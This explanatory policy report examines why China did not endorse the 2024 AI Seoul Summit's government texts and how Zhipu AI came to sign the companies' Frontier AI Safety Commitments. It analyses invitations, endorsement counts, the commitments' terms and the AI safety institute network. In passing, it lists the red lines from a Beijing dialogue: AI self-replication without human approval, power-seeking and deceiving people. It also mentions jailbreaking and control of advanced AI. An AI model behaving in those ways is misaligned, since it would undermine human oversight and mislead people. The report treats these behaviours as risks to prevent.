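# China's non-signature at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit and Zhipu AI's company pledge

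## What happened in Seoul: two meetings, two government texts and one missing name

The AI Seoul Summit was an international meeting on the risks and uses of advanced artificial intelligence. South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted it on 21 and 22 May 2024, six months after Britain held the first summit in the series at Bletchley Park. At Bletchley, 28 countries, including China, and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on the dangers of "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Seoul produced two main government texts, the Seoul Declaration and the Seoul Ministerial Statement. China endorsed neither, although a Chinese official attended the session that led to the second. At the same summit, Zhipu AI, a Beijing developer of large language models, and 15 other companies made a set of voluntary promises called the Frontier AI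 Safety Commitments.

There is little direct evidence of Beijing's reasons for not signing, so any explanation is an inference. The evidence on who met, who was invited and who signed what is much stronger, though published accounts disagree even on these points.

### Two days, two sessions

Organisers and press treated Seoul as a "mini summit", an interim meeting before a full-scale one in France. Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington acknowledged in *The AI Seoul Summit* that attendance and news coverage were both lower than at Bletchley. The hosts also widened the agenda beyond safety, Bletchley's subject, by adding "innovation" and "inclusivity". Inclusivity mainly meant that poorer countries should share in the benefits of AI.

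According to The Asia Business Daily's *One Day Before the 'AI Seoul Summit'*, heads of government were to meet by video link for an hour and a half on the evening of 21 May, the first day, with President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak of the United Kingdom presiding. Ministers met in person on the afternoon of 22 May at the Korea Institute of Science and Technology in Seoul. The South Korean science minister, Lee Jong-ho, and the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, chaired the meeting. The UK government's official programme, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), divides that afternoon into a session on strengthening AI safety and another on "sustainability and resilience", which covered energy use, jobs and disinformation.

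A third event, the AI Global Forum, was held at the same place on the second day. The South Korean foreign ministry organised it, and CSIS describes it as technically a separate conference with mostly the same participants. It had its own business pledge, which is one reason later accounts of who signed what in Seoul sometimes differ.

### The two texts, and what it means to endorse one

Leaders issued the Seoul Declaration on 21 May. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024) reproduces it in full, with an annex on cooperation between AI safety institutes, the state-backed bodies that test advanced models. Ten countries and the European Union endorsed both texts: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

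A day later, 27 countries and the European Union issued the Seoul Ministerial Statement. It made headlines for its plan to identify thresholds for severe risk, meaning the levels of capability at which a model without adequate safeguards would pose such a risk, for example by helping with biological or chemical weapons.

No country signed these texts in the way a state signs a treaty, although newspapers and governments used the word "signed". The Australian department wrote of countries "signing" both documents in one paragraph and "agreeing to" them in the next. The Ministerial Statement opens with "We, the Ministers of", followed by the names of the countries, and being named there is all that endorsement involves. The rest of the statement uses verbs such as "recognize", "affirm" and "plan to". There is no ratification, no penalty and no body to monitor compliance. Tae Yeon Eom, writing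 in the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit*, saw the voluntary promises and lack of clear targets as a sign of how hard it would be to reach enforceable global standards.

An endorsement of this kind creates no legal obligations for a government, but it puts the government on record, and other states can quote the text back at it later. A missing name is harder to interpret, since a government may have objected to the wording, failed to get clearance at home in time, or never been asked to join.

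### Whom the hosts invited

Yoon and Sunak invited Britain's fellow members of the Group of Seven wealthy democracies, along with Australia and Singapore, to the leaders' session. Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs states in *Prime Minister Lawrence Wong's Participation in the Artificial Intelligence Seoul Summit* (2024) that the two hosts personally invited Wong. Heads of international organisations and large technology companies also joined. The countries listed on the Seoul Declaration are exactly the two hosts and the countries they invited.

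*AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity* (Nam, 2024), published in The Korea Times on the eve of the summit, reported that the hosts had left China out of the leaders' session but that Beijing had recently confirmed a "ranking official" for the ministers' session. *Korea, Britain to co-host global AI safety summit this week*, a Korea JoongAng Daily article carried by Daum News, reported the same, citing the presidential office. *AI Seoul Summit to discuss ways to make AI equitable* (2024), a Korea Herald article also on Daum News, quoted a presidential official as saying that China had accepted its invitation to the ministerial meeting.

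Two of the Korean papers, reporting what the presidential office had told them, state outright that China was not invited to the leaders' session. *World leaders seek unity on AI at virtual summit* (2024), a widely read Associated Press story carried by Michigan Public and also drawing on the presidential office, reports that China "doesn't plan to participate" in the online session. A reader could take that to mean that Beijing had turned down an invitation, but the AP's sentence is compatible with the Korean reports and only omits the reason.

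An unnamed official from the presidential office explained in The Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Office* that the invitation had been discussed "mainly among those who attended last year's summit" at Bletchley. China had attended Bletchley, so this explains little unless the official meant the smaller, senior meeting on the second day. CSIS reads the Seoul arrangement as a copy of Bletchley's, with China on the list only for the ministerial meeting.

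The hosts did not invite China to the session where leaders agreed the Seoul Declaration, so China's absence from that text can be explained without any decision by Beijing. Only its absence from the Ministerial Statement could reflect a Chinese choice, because a Chinese official attended the meeting that preceded it.

### Counting participants against endorsers

How unusual was China's position on the second day? Two official documents allow a count. One is the list of participants, which the UK government published under the title *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) and updated three weeks after the event. It has 20 governments on it, China's included. The other is the opening sentence of the Ministerial Statement, with its 27 countries. Set against each other, they give this result:

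| Position | Number | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| On the list of participants and endorsed | 19 | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom, the United States |
| On the list of participants, did not endorse | 1 | China |
| Endorsed, not on the list of participants | 8 | Chile, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria |

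The British list covers the whole summit, so it cannot prove who attended the ministers' session on 22 May. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, is stronger evidence because it lists the main participants in that session alone. It names 19 governments, the same as the British 20 except for Italy, which took part in the leaders' session the evening before and is probably on the British list for that reason. Of those 19 governments, 18 endorsed the statement, as did nine countries not listed as participants. China is the only government on either list that did not endorse it. The Japanese ministry's list of the parties that adopted the statement matches the names in the text exactly.

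Eight countries, including Chile and Kenya, endorsed the Ministerial Statement without a delegation on the participants list. A government evidently did not need to send a delegation to Seoul to join, so the organisers must have gathered some endorsements by other means, perhaps through embassies or by correspondence. A scheduling problem or an official who left early would therefore be a poor explanation for why China did not join. The statement's endorsers were also a mixed group that included India, Indonesia, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, whereas the ten countries behind the Declaration were nearly all close partners of the United States.

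The count does not show what passed between the hosts and the Chinese delegation. No account found describes how drafts of the Ministerial Statement circulated, whether Chinese officials saw one or asked for changes, or whether anyone formally invited China to add its name. The hosts would probably have welcomed China's signature, since China had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and sent someone to the meeting, but no account found confirms this. The claim that "China refused to sign", which is sometimes made, goes further than the evidence does.

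Other figures for the size of the summit range from 19 countries to 30, mostly because writers counted different things. The Asia Business Daily's *The Government Will Step Up to Ensure AI Safety and Sustainability* puts attendance at the ministers' session at 19 countries and names 16 of them, including China, plus the European Union. Adding France, Saudi Arabia and the United States, which it leaves out, brings the total to the Japanese ministry's 19. The newspaper's closing report, *"Promoting Low-Power AI Semiconductors"… 'Seoul Ministerial Statement' Adopted*, counts 21 delegations, which are the 19 countries plus the European Union and the United Nations.

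That closing report also says that "28 countries" adopted the statement. The correct figure is 27 countries and the European Union. A photo caption from the South Korean agency Yonhap, in the Philippine News Agency's *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI*, is closer with "28 countries and international organizations". On a separate page, Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources writes that Australia took part with 27 other countries and the European Union. No attendance list is that long, but 28 happens to be the number of countries that either took part or endorsed. The British programme mentions representatives from 30 countries "who are participating in the International AI Safety Report", a scientific assessment that grew out of Bletchley. The figure probably describes the countries behind that assessment, since both attendance lists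 are much shorter.

### Who spoke for China

China's delegate at Bletchley was Wu Zhaohui, vice minister of science and technology. He was missing from the official photograph of the senior meeting on the second day, but The Japan Times (2023) reported that his ministry issued a statement the day after the summit saying he had attended that meeting too. For Seoul, searches in English, Korean and Chinese found no page that gives the name, rank or ministry of the Chinese official at the ministers' session, or anything that official said. The Korean and Chinese searches returned almost only English pages, so they may well have missed a ministry notice or local report that names the official.

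The only remaining evidence is how sources described China's delegate. Nam's "ranking official" suggests some seniority, while the AP mentions only "a representative". The session's title does not establish the delegate's rank, because ministers were not the only people there. Duffy and Fendorf (2024), in the Council on Foreign Relations bulletin *Cyber Week in Review*, describe a meeting of digital ministers and ambassadors, and Japan sent a parliamentary vice-minister. China's delegate could have been a vice minister from Beijing, as at Bletchley, or a diplomat already posted to Seoul, but the evidence does not show which. The difference would matter because a diplomat standing in for a ministry would be less likely to have authority to agree to a text on the spot.

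Chinese organisations attended as well as the government. The British list of attending organisations includes the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the technology company Tencent and Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety. Tencent did not join the companies' pledge. Zhipu AI and the American company Inflection AI joined the pledge but are not on the list.

The only known Chinese remarks from the ministers' session are those of Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, which his organisation published afterwards. Tse told the ministers that the uncertainty over AI's future called for precaution and for international "red lines", meaning risks that the world might find intolerable. He wanted every country that develops frontier models to test them continuously, to give early warning as a model neared a red line, and he wanted responses agreed in advance for when a model crossed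 a risk threshold. He said that at least one major government-affiliated think tank and two government-funded laboratories in China were already testing models for threats such as cyberattacks and "jailbreaking", the use of prompts to get around a model's safeguards.

Much of this resembles what ministers from 27 countries signed that afternoon. But Tse was an invited guest from civil society with no mandate from Beijing, so his speech cannot be taken as the government's position. It does show that a Chinese participant advocated shared thresholds at the meeting.

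### How the press and the governments treated the gap

Reporters noticed the missing name at once. Landi (2024) reported for the Press Association that day, in *Nations agree to develop shared risk thresholds for AI*, that China had been involved in the talks but had not signed. The regulatory news service MLex reported in *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) that China was present at the ministerial meetings "but is not part of the agreements". Two days later Jackson (2024) wrote for TechRepublic, in *AI Seoul Summit*, that China "notably" had not signed. Trivium China summed up China's approach as "I'll come to your party – but I won't have fun" in *China holds back at Seoul AI summit* (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy.

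The three news reports note that China did not sign but give no reason, and none includes a comment on it from any government official. Donelan's closing statement, which Landi quotes at length, covers the "Bletchley Effect" and the next phase of work on thresholds but does not mention China. The closing remarks of Lee Jong-ho and the South Korean foreign minister, Cho Tae-yeol, as The Asia Business Daily reported them, do not mention China either. One would expect this of hosts who wanted to present the summit as a success and keep China in the series. Eom reports that the South Korean president's office suggested continued engagement might bring Chinese leaders to later summits.

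The Chinese state-run newspaper China Daily covered the summit the next morning in *AI safety, innovation highlighted at Seoul meeting* (Yang, 2024). The article lists the parties to the Seoul Declaration, reports that Zhipu AI had joined the companies' commitments, and notes that fewer countries attended than at Bletchley. It does not mention the Ministerial Statement or China's own delegation. Concordia AI, which follows Chinese AI policy closely, later surveyed the country's AI diplomacy in *AI Safety in China* (2025) and mentioned Seoul only for Zhipu's pledge.

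The only official explanation that has come to light is the South Korean remark about invitations, which concerns the leaders' session. Beijing, London and Seoul have not explained why China did not sign the Ministerial Statement, so every account of its reasons is an outsider's reconstruction.

### Two mistakes to avoid

Eom's otherwise useful article for the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada notes that no Chinese official attended the leaders' session. It then says that the hosts invited Chinese representatives and companies to both of the second day's events, where they "signed ministerial and business statements". But the Chinese government did not sign the Ministerial Statement. China is not among the 27 countries named in its opening sentence, and the Japanese ministry's list, the Press Association and MLex all agree. Eom may have assumed that the "28 countries" mentioned in several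 reports from Seoul were the same 28, including China, that had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. Zhipu's pledge may have added to the confusion.

The second mistake is to confuse two summits. In September 2024 Seoul hosted another meeting on AI, the Responsible AI in the Military Domain summit, where China also took part but did not endorse the resulting non-binding text. Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024), an AFP story, is about this September summit. Fox News reported that when journalists pressed the Chinese foreign ministry about the summit, a spokesperson said that China had sent a delegation and set out its principles, but did not say why it had withheld its support. The September text concerned weapons and military decisions, so the Chinese comment on it is not evidence of what Beijing thought about severe-risk thresholds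 in May.

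## What Zhipu AI promised and how it came to be on the list

The companies' pledge came before either of the government texts. On 21 May, before leaders met online that evening, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 developers had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Naver and Samsung Electronics were from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere from Canada and Mistral AI from France. Zhipu.ai was the only Chinese developer on the list.

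British officials emphasized Zhipu's participation. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) names Zhipu in its second paragraph, before the full list, and notes that the signatories include companies from "the world's two biggest AI powers".

### The promises, outcome by outcome

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy made that September, contains the full text. It consists of a preamble, eight numbered paragraphs under three "outcomes", and some definitions. The only promise with a date is in the preamble, where each company agrees to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the next summit, which France held in February 2025. In a safety framework, a company explains how it measures severe risks, which of them it would find intolerable, and what it would do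 if it reached them.

Outcome 1 covers risk management and takes up five of the eight paragraphs. In the first, companies promise to assess the risks of their frontier models "across the AI lifecycle". They must do so before deployment, but before and during training only "as appropriate". The assessments should consider what the model can do, where people will use it and how well the safeguards work. They should also consider, "as appropriate", the results of outside tests by independent evaluators, the companies' home governments or other bodies that those governments choose.

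Under the second paragraph, each company sets thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and checks whether a model has crossed one or is getting close. The company should explain how it chose its thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations. A threshold may be based on a model's capabilities, estimated risk, safeguards or deployment setting, as long as someone can tell whether the model has crossed it.

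The third and fourth paragraphs cover how companies will stay below the thresholds. Companies must describe their safeguards, such as changes to a model's behaviour and strong security for unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). They must also set out in advance what they will do if a model reaches a threshold, and continue developing or deploying it only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below that level. "In the extreme", if no safeguard can achieve this, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". In the fifth paragraph, they promise to keep investing in all of this work.

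The press focused on the promise to stop and often paraphrased it loosely. In a Council on Foreign Relations bulletin, Duffy and Fendorf described companies agreeing to "shut down" their most advanced models, although the text does not mention withdrawing a model already in use. The Korea Times' *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum* described a promise not to develop AI that humans cannot control. The actual commitment covers any severe risk that a company itself judges to be above its threshold, and these risks need not include loss of control.

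In Outcome 2, a single paragraph on accountability, companies promise to assign roles, responsibilities and "sufficient resources" for keeping the first five commitments.

Under Outcome 3, which covers openness, companies promise to report publicly on how they carry out the commitments, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree that outweighs the benefit to society. They should still share what they withhold with "trusted actors", including their home governments, "as appropriate". The last paragraph requires them to explain "how, if at all," governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing their models and checking that they follow their frameworks, so a company that involved no outsiders could comply by saying so.

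The companies also affirm a list of existing good practices in the preamble. These include having both staff and outsiders red-team their models, which means attacking them to find weaknesses. The companies also agree to protect unreleased weights against hackers and insiders, encourage outsiders to report flaws, help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, and publish their models' capabilities and limits.

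### What the text leaves to each company

The commitments are voluntary and provide for no regulator, no penalty and no outside body to decide whether a company has kept them. Each company chooses its own thresholds, measures its own models and judges the result. In May 2024 the companies had not specified what the extreme risks would be, as Duffy and Fendorf observed, but each planned to do so later in its own framework. A company may also change its approach afterwards if it publicly explains why, so it could loosen a threshold without breaking its commitments.

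Politico reported in April 2024 that three of the four developers that had agreed at Bletchley to give Britain's AI safety institute access to models before release had yet to do so. Computer Weekly, a British trade magazine, later asked the UK government's technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments and whether voluntary ones were enough. A spokesperson replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" and did not mention mandatory rules. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the pledge in a comment that the government published with its announcement, but said that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany it.

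The commitments apply only to "frontier AI", which the text defines as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". On a strict reading, a company whose best model trails the leaders has no frontier model, and so has nothing to assess or hold back. Zhipu could in principle have claimed this exemption, but that would have been awkward because it had just let two governments publicly present it as a frontier developer.

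The other definition is of "home government", the government of the country where a company has its headquarters, which for Zhipu is China. If Zhipu consults a government about its thresholds, or shares details too sensitive to publish, the text points it to the Chinese government. It does not oblige the company to open its models to British or South Korean testers. Thresholds should also "align with relevant international agreements" to which the home government is a party. China did not endorse the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which includes a plan for shared severe-risk thresholds, so this provision does not extend the statement to Zhipu.

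These clauses help explain how Zhipu could sign when the Chinese government did not. The company could join without accepting any foreign oversight or contradicting any position Beijing had taken. The text does not show whether Beijing had a say in the decision.

The commitments also contain no rule on open release, which means publishing a model's weights for anyone to download, as Zhipu had done with several of its models. The security promises apply only to "unreleased" weights, so a company could still release weights openly, although in principle it would first have to judge whether the risks stayed below its thresholds.

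### Zhipu AI in May 2024

Zhipu grew out of research by the Knowledge Engineering Group in the computer science department at Tsinghua University in Beijing, according to the Beijing government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026). TechNode's *Alibaba-backed Zhipu AI preps IPO, first among China's top six AI unicorns* (2025) dates the spin-off to 2019 and the start of Zhipu's work on large language models to 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. The organisers of a scientific dialogue list Zhang Peng as founder and chief executive. He signed international statements and spoke for the company in public. Tang Jie, its chief scientist, wrote the internal letter marking Zhipu's stock market debut in Hong Kong, according to TechNode's *Zhipu AI becomes the world's first public company centered on AGI foundation* (2026).

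Zhipu AI calls its models GLM. In its draft listing document for the Hong Kong exchange, the company dates the GLM training framework to 2021 and the open release of GLM-130B, its first model on the scale of 100 billion parameters, to 2022. GLM-130B worked in Chinese and English. The chatbot ChatGLM followed, along with a small version, ChatGLM-6B, that could run on a single graphics processor. Zhipu described its founding aim as progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. This aim was closer to that of OpenAI or Anthropic than to that of a company that builds AI into existing products.

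Zhipu was still a small business when it made the pledge. It reported revenue of 124.5 million yuan (about $18 million) for 2023 and 44.9 million yuan for the first half of 2024, which included the Seoul summit. Revenue for all of 2024 was 312.4 million yuan, so most of it came after the pledge.

However, the larger companies Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan and Xiaomi had invested in Zhipu, according to a Reuters report of 21 May carried by The Hindu. State-linked funds had also invested, which bears on who decided to make the pledge.

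Estimates of Zhipu's market rank vary with the measure. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) places it third by market share among Chinese companies selling language models to businesses. Zhipu's listing document, citing the consultancy Frost & Sullivan, places it second among all Chinese developers of general-purpose models by 2024 revenue, with 6.6 per cent of the market, and first among independent developers. Zhipu had reason to choose a flattering measure for investors, but both sources place it near the top of a fragmented market, so it was a credible Chinese signatory. It could not represent the whole industry, since Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent did not sign.

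### From a Beijing dialogue to the Seoul list

Ten weeks before Seoul, Zhang Peng signed a stronger statement on AI risk than the pledge the 16 companies would sign there. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, held its second session in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. The Safe AI Forum organised it with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* reports that 24 experts signed the resulting statement, including the Turing Award winners Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. The organisers' list of signatories, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, includes Zhang.

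The signatories set out five red lines for AI systems:

- copying or improving themselves without human approval
- seeking power
- helping people to develop weapons, including biological and chemical ones
- carrying out cyberattacks
- deceiving people

They also called on governments to register large training runs. According to Concordia AI, they wanted more than a third of AI research spending to go to safety. The Seoul commitments contain no common list of dangers and no spending target.

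Concordia AI found it remarkable that Zhang and Li Hang of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, signed the statement, because neither had previously voiced major concern about frontier risks. But it cautioned that the statement did not bind either company to any concrete safety measure. ByteDance did not join the Seoul commitments two months later, so an executive's signature in Beijing did not guarantee that the company would follow. The dialogue shows that Zhipu's chief executive was already willing to appear publicly with foreign scientists on this subject.

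The dialogue may also have put Zhang in contact with the British government. Concordia AI counts British officials among the signatories of the text he signed, and Britain was one of the summit's two hosts. It would have been natural for Britain to approach him about Seoul, but no source links the two events.

Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, gives the only account found of how the organisers recruited Chinese companies. He writes that the "creators" of the commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit, once they realised how much Chinese participation would matter. He does not name the companies, describe their answers or give a source, but the claim is plausible. Carnegie took part in the summit and its president contributed a comment to the British announcement, so Singer's colleagues were in a position to know.

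Singer presents the organisers' outreach to Chinese companies as a sign that the others' absence was "not necessarily due to lack of interest". But it shows only that the organisers were interested, not what the companies thought. Singer also doesn't say whether the organisers approached Zhipu or Zhipu volunteered. Most likely, the organisers asked several Chinese developers and only Zhipu agreed in time, but the evidence for this is one sentence in an article written eight months after the event.

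Zhipu explained little about how it came to join. In the British announcement, Zhang said that AGI "holds the promise of transforming numerous aspects of our lives" and brings a "crucial responsibility" to ensure safety. He called for "robust safety measures to align AI systems with human values and ethical standards", but did not mention thresholds, a safety framework or the French deadline. Some other signatories were more specific. Reid Hoffman of Inflection AI looked forward to discussing his company's framework in France, and Anna Makanju of OpenAI pointed to the one her company already had. Several others, including G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, were as general as Zhang. A Chinese report on the pledge included a translation of part of his statement but no further explanation from the company.

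According to the same report, Zhipu had recently used an invited talk at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, to announce a programme like OpenAI's "superalignment" project, which aimed to keep AI systems much more capable than humans under control. Zhipu had also described more ordinary safeguards in its existing GLM-4V model, meant to prevent harmful or unethical output and protect users' privacy. These measures suggest that safety was already part of how Zhipu presented itself before Seoul, though neither amounts to a severe-risk threshold.

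In June 2024, a few weeks after Zhipu signed the pledge, the chief executives of four Chinese language-model start-ups discussed safety at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's conference. Zhipu's chief executive used the occasion to highlight the company's part in the Seoul commitments, according to Concordia AI's review of the year. Zhipu is unlikely to have publicized the pledge to a Beijing audience if it had signed without permission or regretted signing.

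The British announcement also included praise from three Chinese experts outside the company, none of whom spoke for the government. Ya-Qin Zhang, a dean at Tsinghua, welcomed commitments by "Chinese, American and international firms". Zeng Yi, the director of the Center for Long-term AI, wanted companies' thresholds to be compatible, and Brian Tse of Concordia AI said the commitments would hold developers accountable. The hosts had evidently made an effort to gather Chinese support.

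### The second company pledge, and Tencent's absence from both

A day after the commitments, another group of companies announced the Seoul AI Business Pledge at the AI Global Forum, which ran alongside the ministers' session. The Korea Times names 14 signatories, none of them Chinese. They promised to develop AI responsibly, share its benefits widely, work on watermarks for AI-generated content, and exchange good practice on safety frameworks. The newspaper's account mentions no thresholds or promises to halt development.

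The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's article was wrong about the business statement as well as the ministerial one. Zhipu made its pledge on the first day, and no Chinese company joined the second day's pledge.

The UK government's list of participants includes 17 companies. Comparing it with the signatories of the two pledges gives the following result:

| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Seoul AI Business Pledge | On the list of participants | Companies |
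|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics |
| Yes | No | Yes | Amazon, G42, Meta, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI |
| Yes | No | No | Inflection AI, Zhipu AI |
| No | Yes | Yes | LG AI Research, SK Telecom |
| No | Yes | No | Adobe, Kakao, KT, Salesforce |
| No | No | Yes | Tencent |

Companies, like governments, could evidently join without sending anyone to Seoul, which may explain why Zhipu is not on the list of participants. The commitments also stayed open after the summit. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, and MLex (2025) reported that the chip designer Nvidia was among them.

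Tencent is harder to explain. It was the only company on the list of participants that made neither pledge, much as China stood alone among the governments. The hosts had clearly not excluded it, and it had invested in Zhipu, which did sign. Tencent may have disliked the promise on thresholds, failed to get internal approval in time, or seen no benefit in making a promise to foreign governments. It may also have followed Beijing's lead. No known public statement from the company shows which explanation is right.

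A general reluctance to make safety promises is the weakest of the possible explanations. In December 2024 Tencent and Zhipu were among 17 Chinese companies that joined a domestic set of AI Safety Commitments, which an industry alliance announced under the guidance of China's industry ministry. Singer finds close similarities between that text and the Seoul one, including some identical wording, but also a substantive difference. The Seoul commitments centre on red lines and what a company will do when a model crosses them, while the Chinese text puts more weight on data security, infrastructure and open-source safeguards.

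## The case that the summit's design kept China out

One explanation for China's missing signature is that the hosts, South Korea and the United Kingdom, built a summit with an inner and an outer circle and put China in the outer one. The inner circle, made up of the leaders of ten countries and the European Union, met first. By the time a Chinese official joined the ministers' session on 22 May, those leaders had already settled the summit's three themes, agreed the Seoul Declaration, and agreed to link their AI safety institutes in a network without China. MLex reported that the ministers then pledged to "focus on actionable items" that would put the leaders' themes into practice. A government has little reason to endorse the follow-up to a declaration it had no part in, since it would be promising to carry out other governments' plans.

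The order of events strengthens the argument. At Bletchley, China agreed to the Bletchley Declaration with everyone else on the opening day, and a smaller group met the next day. Seoul put the smaller group's meeting first. CSIS is right that Seoul followed Bletchley's invitation list, but China arrived after the smaller group had finished its work.

### Who makes the argument

None of the published analyses found for this report makes this whole argument about Seoul. CSIS and Nam report whom the hosts invited but do not claim that the guest list caused China to withhold its endorsement. Landi (2024), in *Safety institutes to form 'international network' to boost AI research and tests*, calls China "notably absent" from the institutes' agreement and notes that it had no representative at the leaders' session. He does not connect either absence to the ministers' text, which was not yet public.

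Indirect support comes from Singer (2024). In *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, he calls Britain's decision to invite China to Bletchley politically difficult but correct. He credits it with bringing China and the United States into the same declaration, and adds that Chinese leaders now repeatedly praise Bletchley's role. If the invitation helped win China's signature in 2023, a partial invitation might have lost it in 2024. Singer does not draw this conclusion or discuss why China did not sign the Seoul texts.

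In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 commentary for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Adan, Guest and Araujo expected that the United States and its allies "might be reluctant" to let the Chinese government into the network. This supports the claim that China was shut out, but doesn't show how Beijing reacted.

### The second day at Bletchley

China's participation in the smaller group had already been awkward at Bletchley. Britain described the senior meeting that Sunak chaired on the second day as a gathering of "like-minded" governments. Vice Minister Wu Zhaohui attended, according to his ministry, but he was missing from Britain's public list of participants, the official handshakes and the group photograph. Reuters asked the ministry why, and the ministry referred the question to the British (*China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting*,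 2023).

Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, had given a reason the day before the meeting, telling Bloomberg TV that some sessions were for like-minded countries, so it "might not be appropriate for China to join". Reuters suggested two other reasons. Wu was junior to the other participants, who included the American vice president and the president of the European Commission. China also did not back that day's agreement on testing AI models, so Britain may have wanted to present a united front. The Chinese ministry declined to say why China had not joined the testing agreement.

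Chinese officials therefore had grounds to expect second-class treatment in Seoul. But the episode also counts against the exclusion argument. If Wu attended the smaller meeting, as his ministry said, then being included did not lead China to endorse the outcome. Reuters does not report whether Wu had any say in the testing agreement or simply heard it announced.

### Why the hosts wanted a smaller group

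Sunak had to defend any Chinese presence at the summit to critics in Britain. His predecessor, Liz Truss, wrote to urge him to reconsider China's invitation to Bletchley, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023). Other British lawmakers questioned whether a technological rival and military threat belonged in meetings about sensitive technology. In a written answer, *China* (UK Parliament, 2023), the technology minister Paul Scully described the government's policy as protecting British institutions, aligning with partners and engaging with China where this served the national interest. A two-tier summit suited that policy because Sunak could align with partners in one session and engage with China in another.

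South Korean officials were less explicit. Apart from the presidential office's remark that the invitations followed Bletchley's, they came closest to giving a reason when a senior official in that office told reporters that AI safety was a matter of national security and that AI-generated fake news threatened "freedom and democracy from our perspective", according to a Korea Herald article carried by Asia News Network. A host with this view would probably find it easier to discuss AI safety with other democracies. Eom, in his article for the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, takes "like-minded countries" to mean democracies.

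The presidential office said Chinese leaders might attend later summits, so it did not want to shut Beijing out for good. The hosts may well have seen the ministers' session as a first step for China, but Beijing considers itself a leading AI power and could easily have taken it as a demotion.

### A network of institutes without China

The most practical result of the leaders' session was the annex to the Declaration, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). In it the ten countries and the European Union declare a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". They list what their AI safety institutes and similar bodies might do together:

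- share information about models, including their capabilities, limitations and risks
- monitor harms and safety incidents
- exchange or jointly create tests and data sets
- set up shared technical resources
- promote good research security

The statement says only that cooperation "may include" these steps. It also limits joint work on tests and data sets, and the sharing of information about models, to what is "appropriate". Even so, it describes closer cooperation than the Bletchley Declaration required.

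China had no place in the statement for three reasons. The statement came from the leaders' group, which China had not been invited to join. It also built on the second day of the Bletchley summit. The leaders expressly acknowledge the chair's statement on safety testing from that session, and China had not backed the testing agreement reached there. Finally, Adan and colleagues point out that China had no official national institute at the time.

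Distrust explains China's absence better than its lack of an institute, which cannot have been decisive. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) counts Kenya and Australia among the network's initial members, although neither had clearly said whether it would set up an institute. China already had several state-backed organisations testing models. Test results can reveal how a model might help with a cyberattack, and Adan and colleagues note that governments may not want to share such findings with a rival. They add that the United States in particular had raised concerns about China's potential misuse of AI.

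China's delegate almost certainly noticed the arrangement. The first part of the ministers' session included presentations by existing safety institutes and a discussion of international cooperation on testing, according to Concordia AI. The delegate, if present throughout, would have heard about the work of a group whose members had agreed the previous evening to work together. Brian Tse of Concordia AI asked in that session for a testing network "covering the key hubs of frontier AI development", which would have to include China. When the network formally launched in San Francisco that November, its members were nine countries and the European Commission, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024). Kenya had joined, Germany and Italy no longer had separate seats, and China was still not a member.

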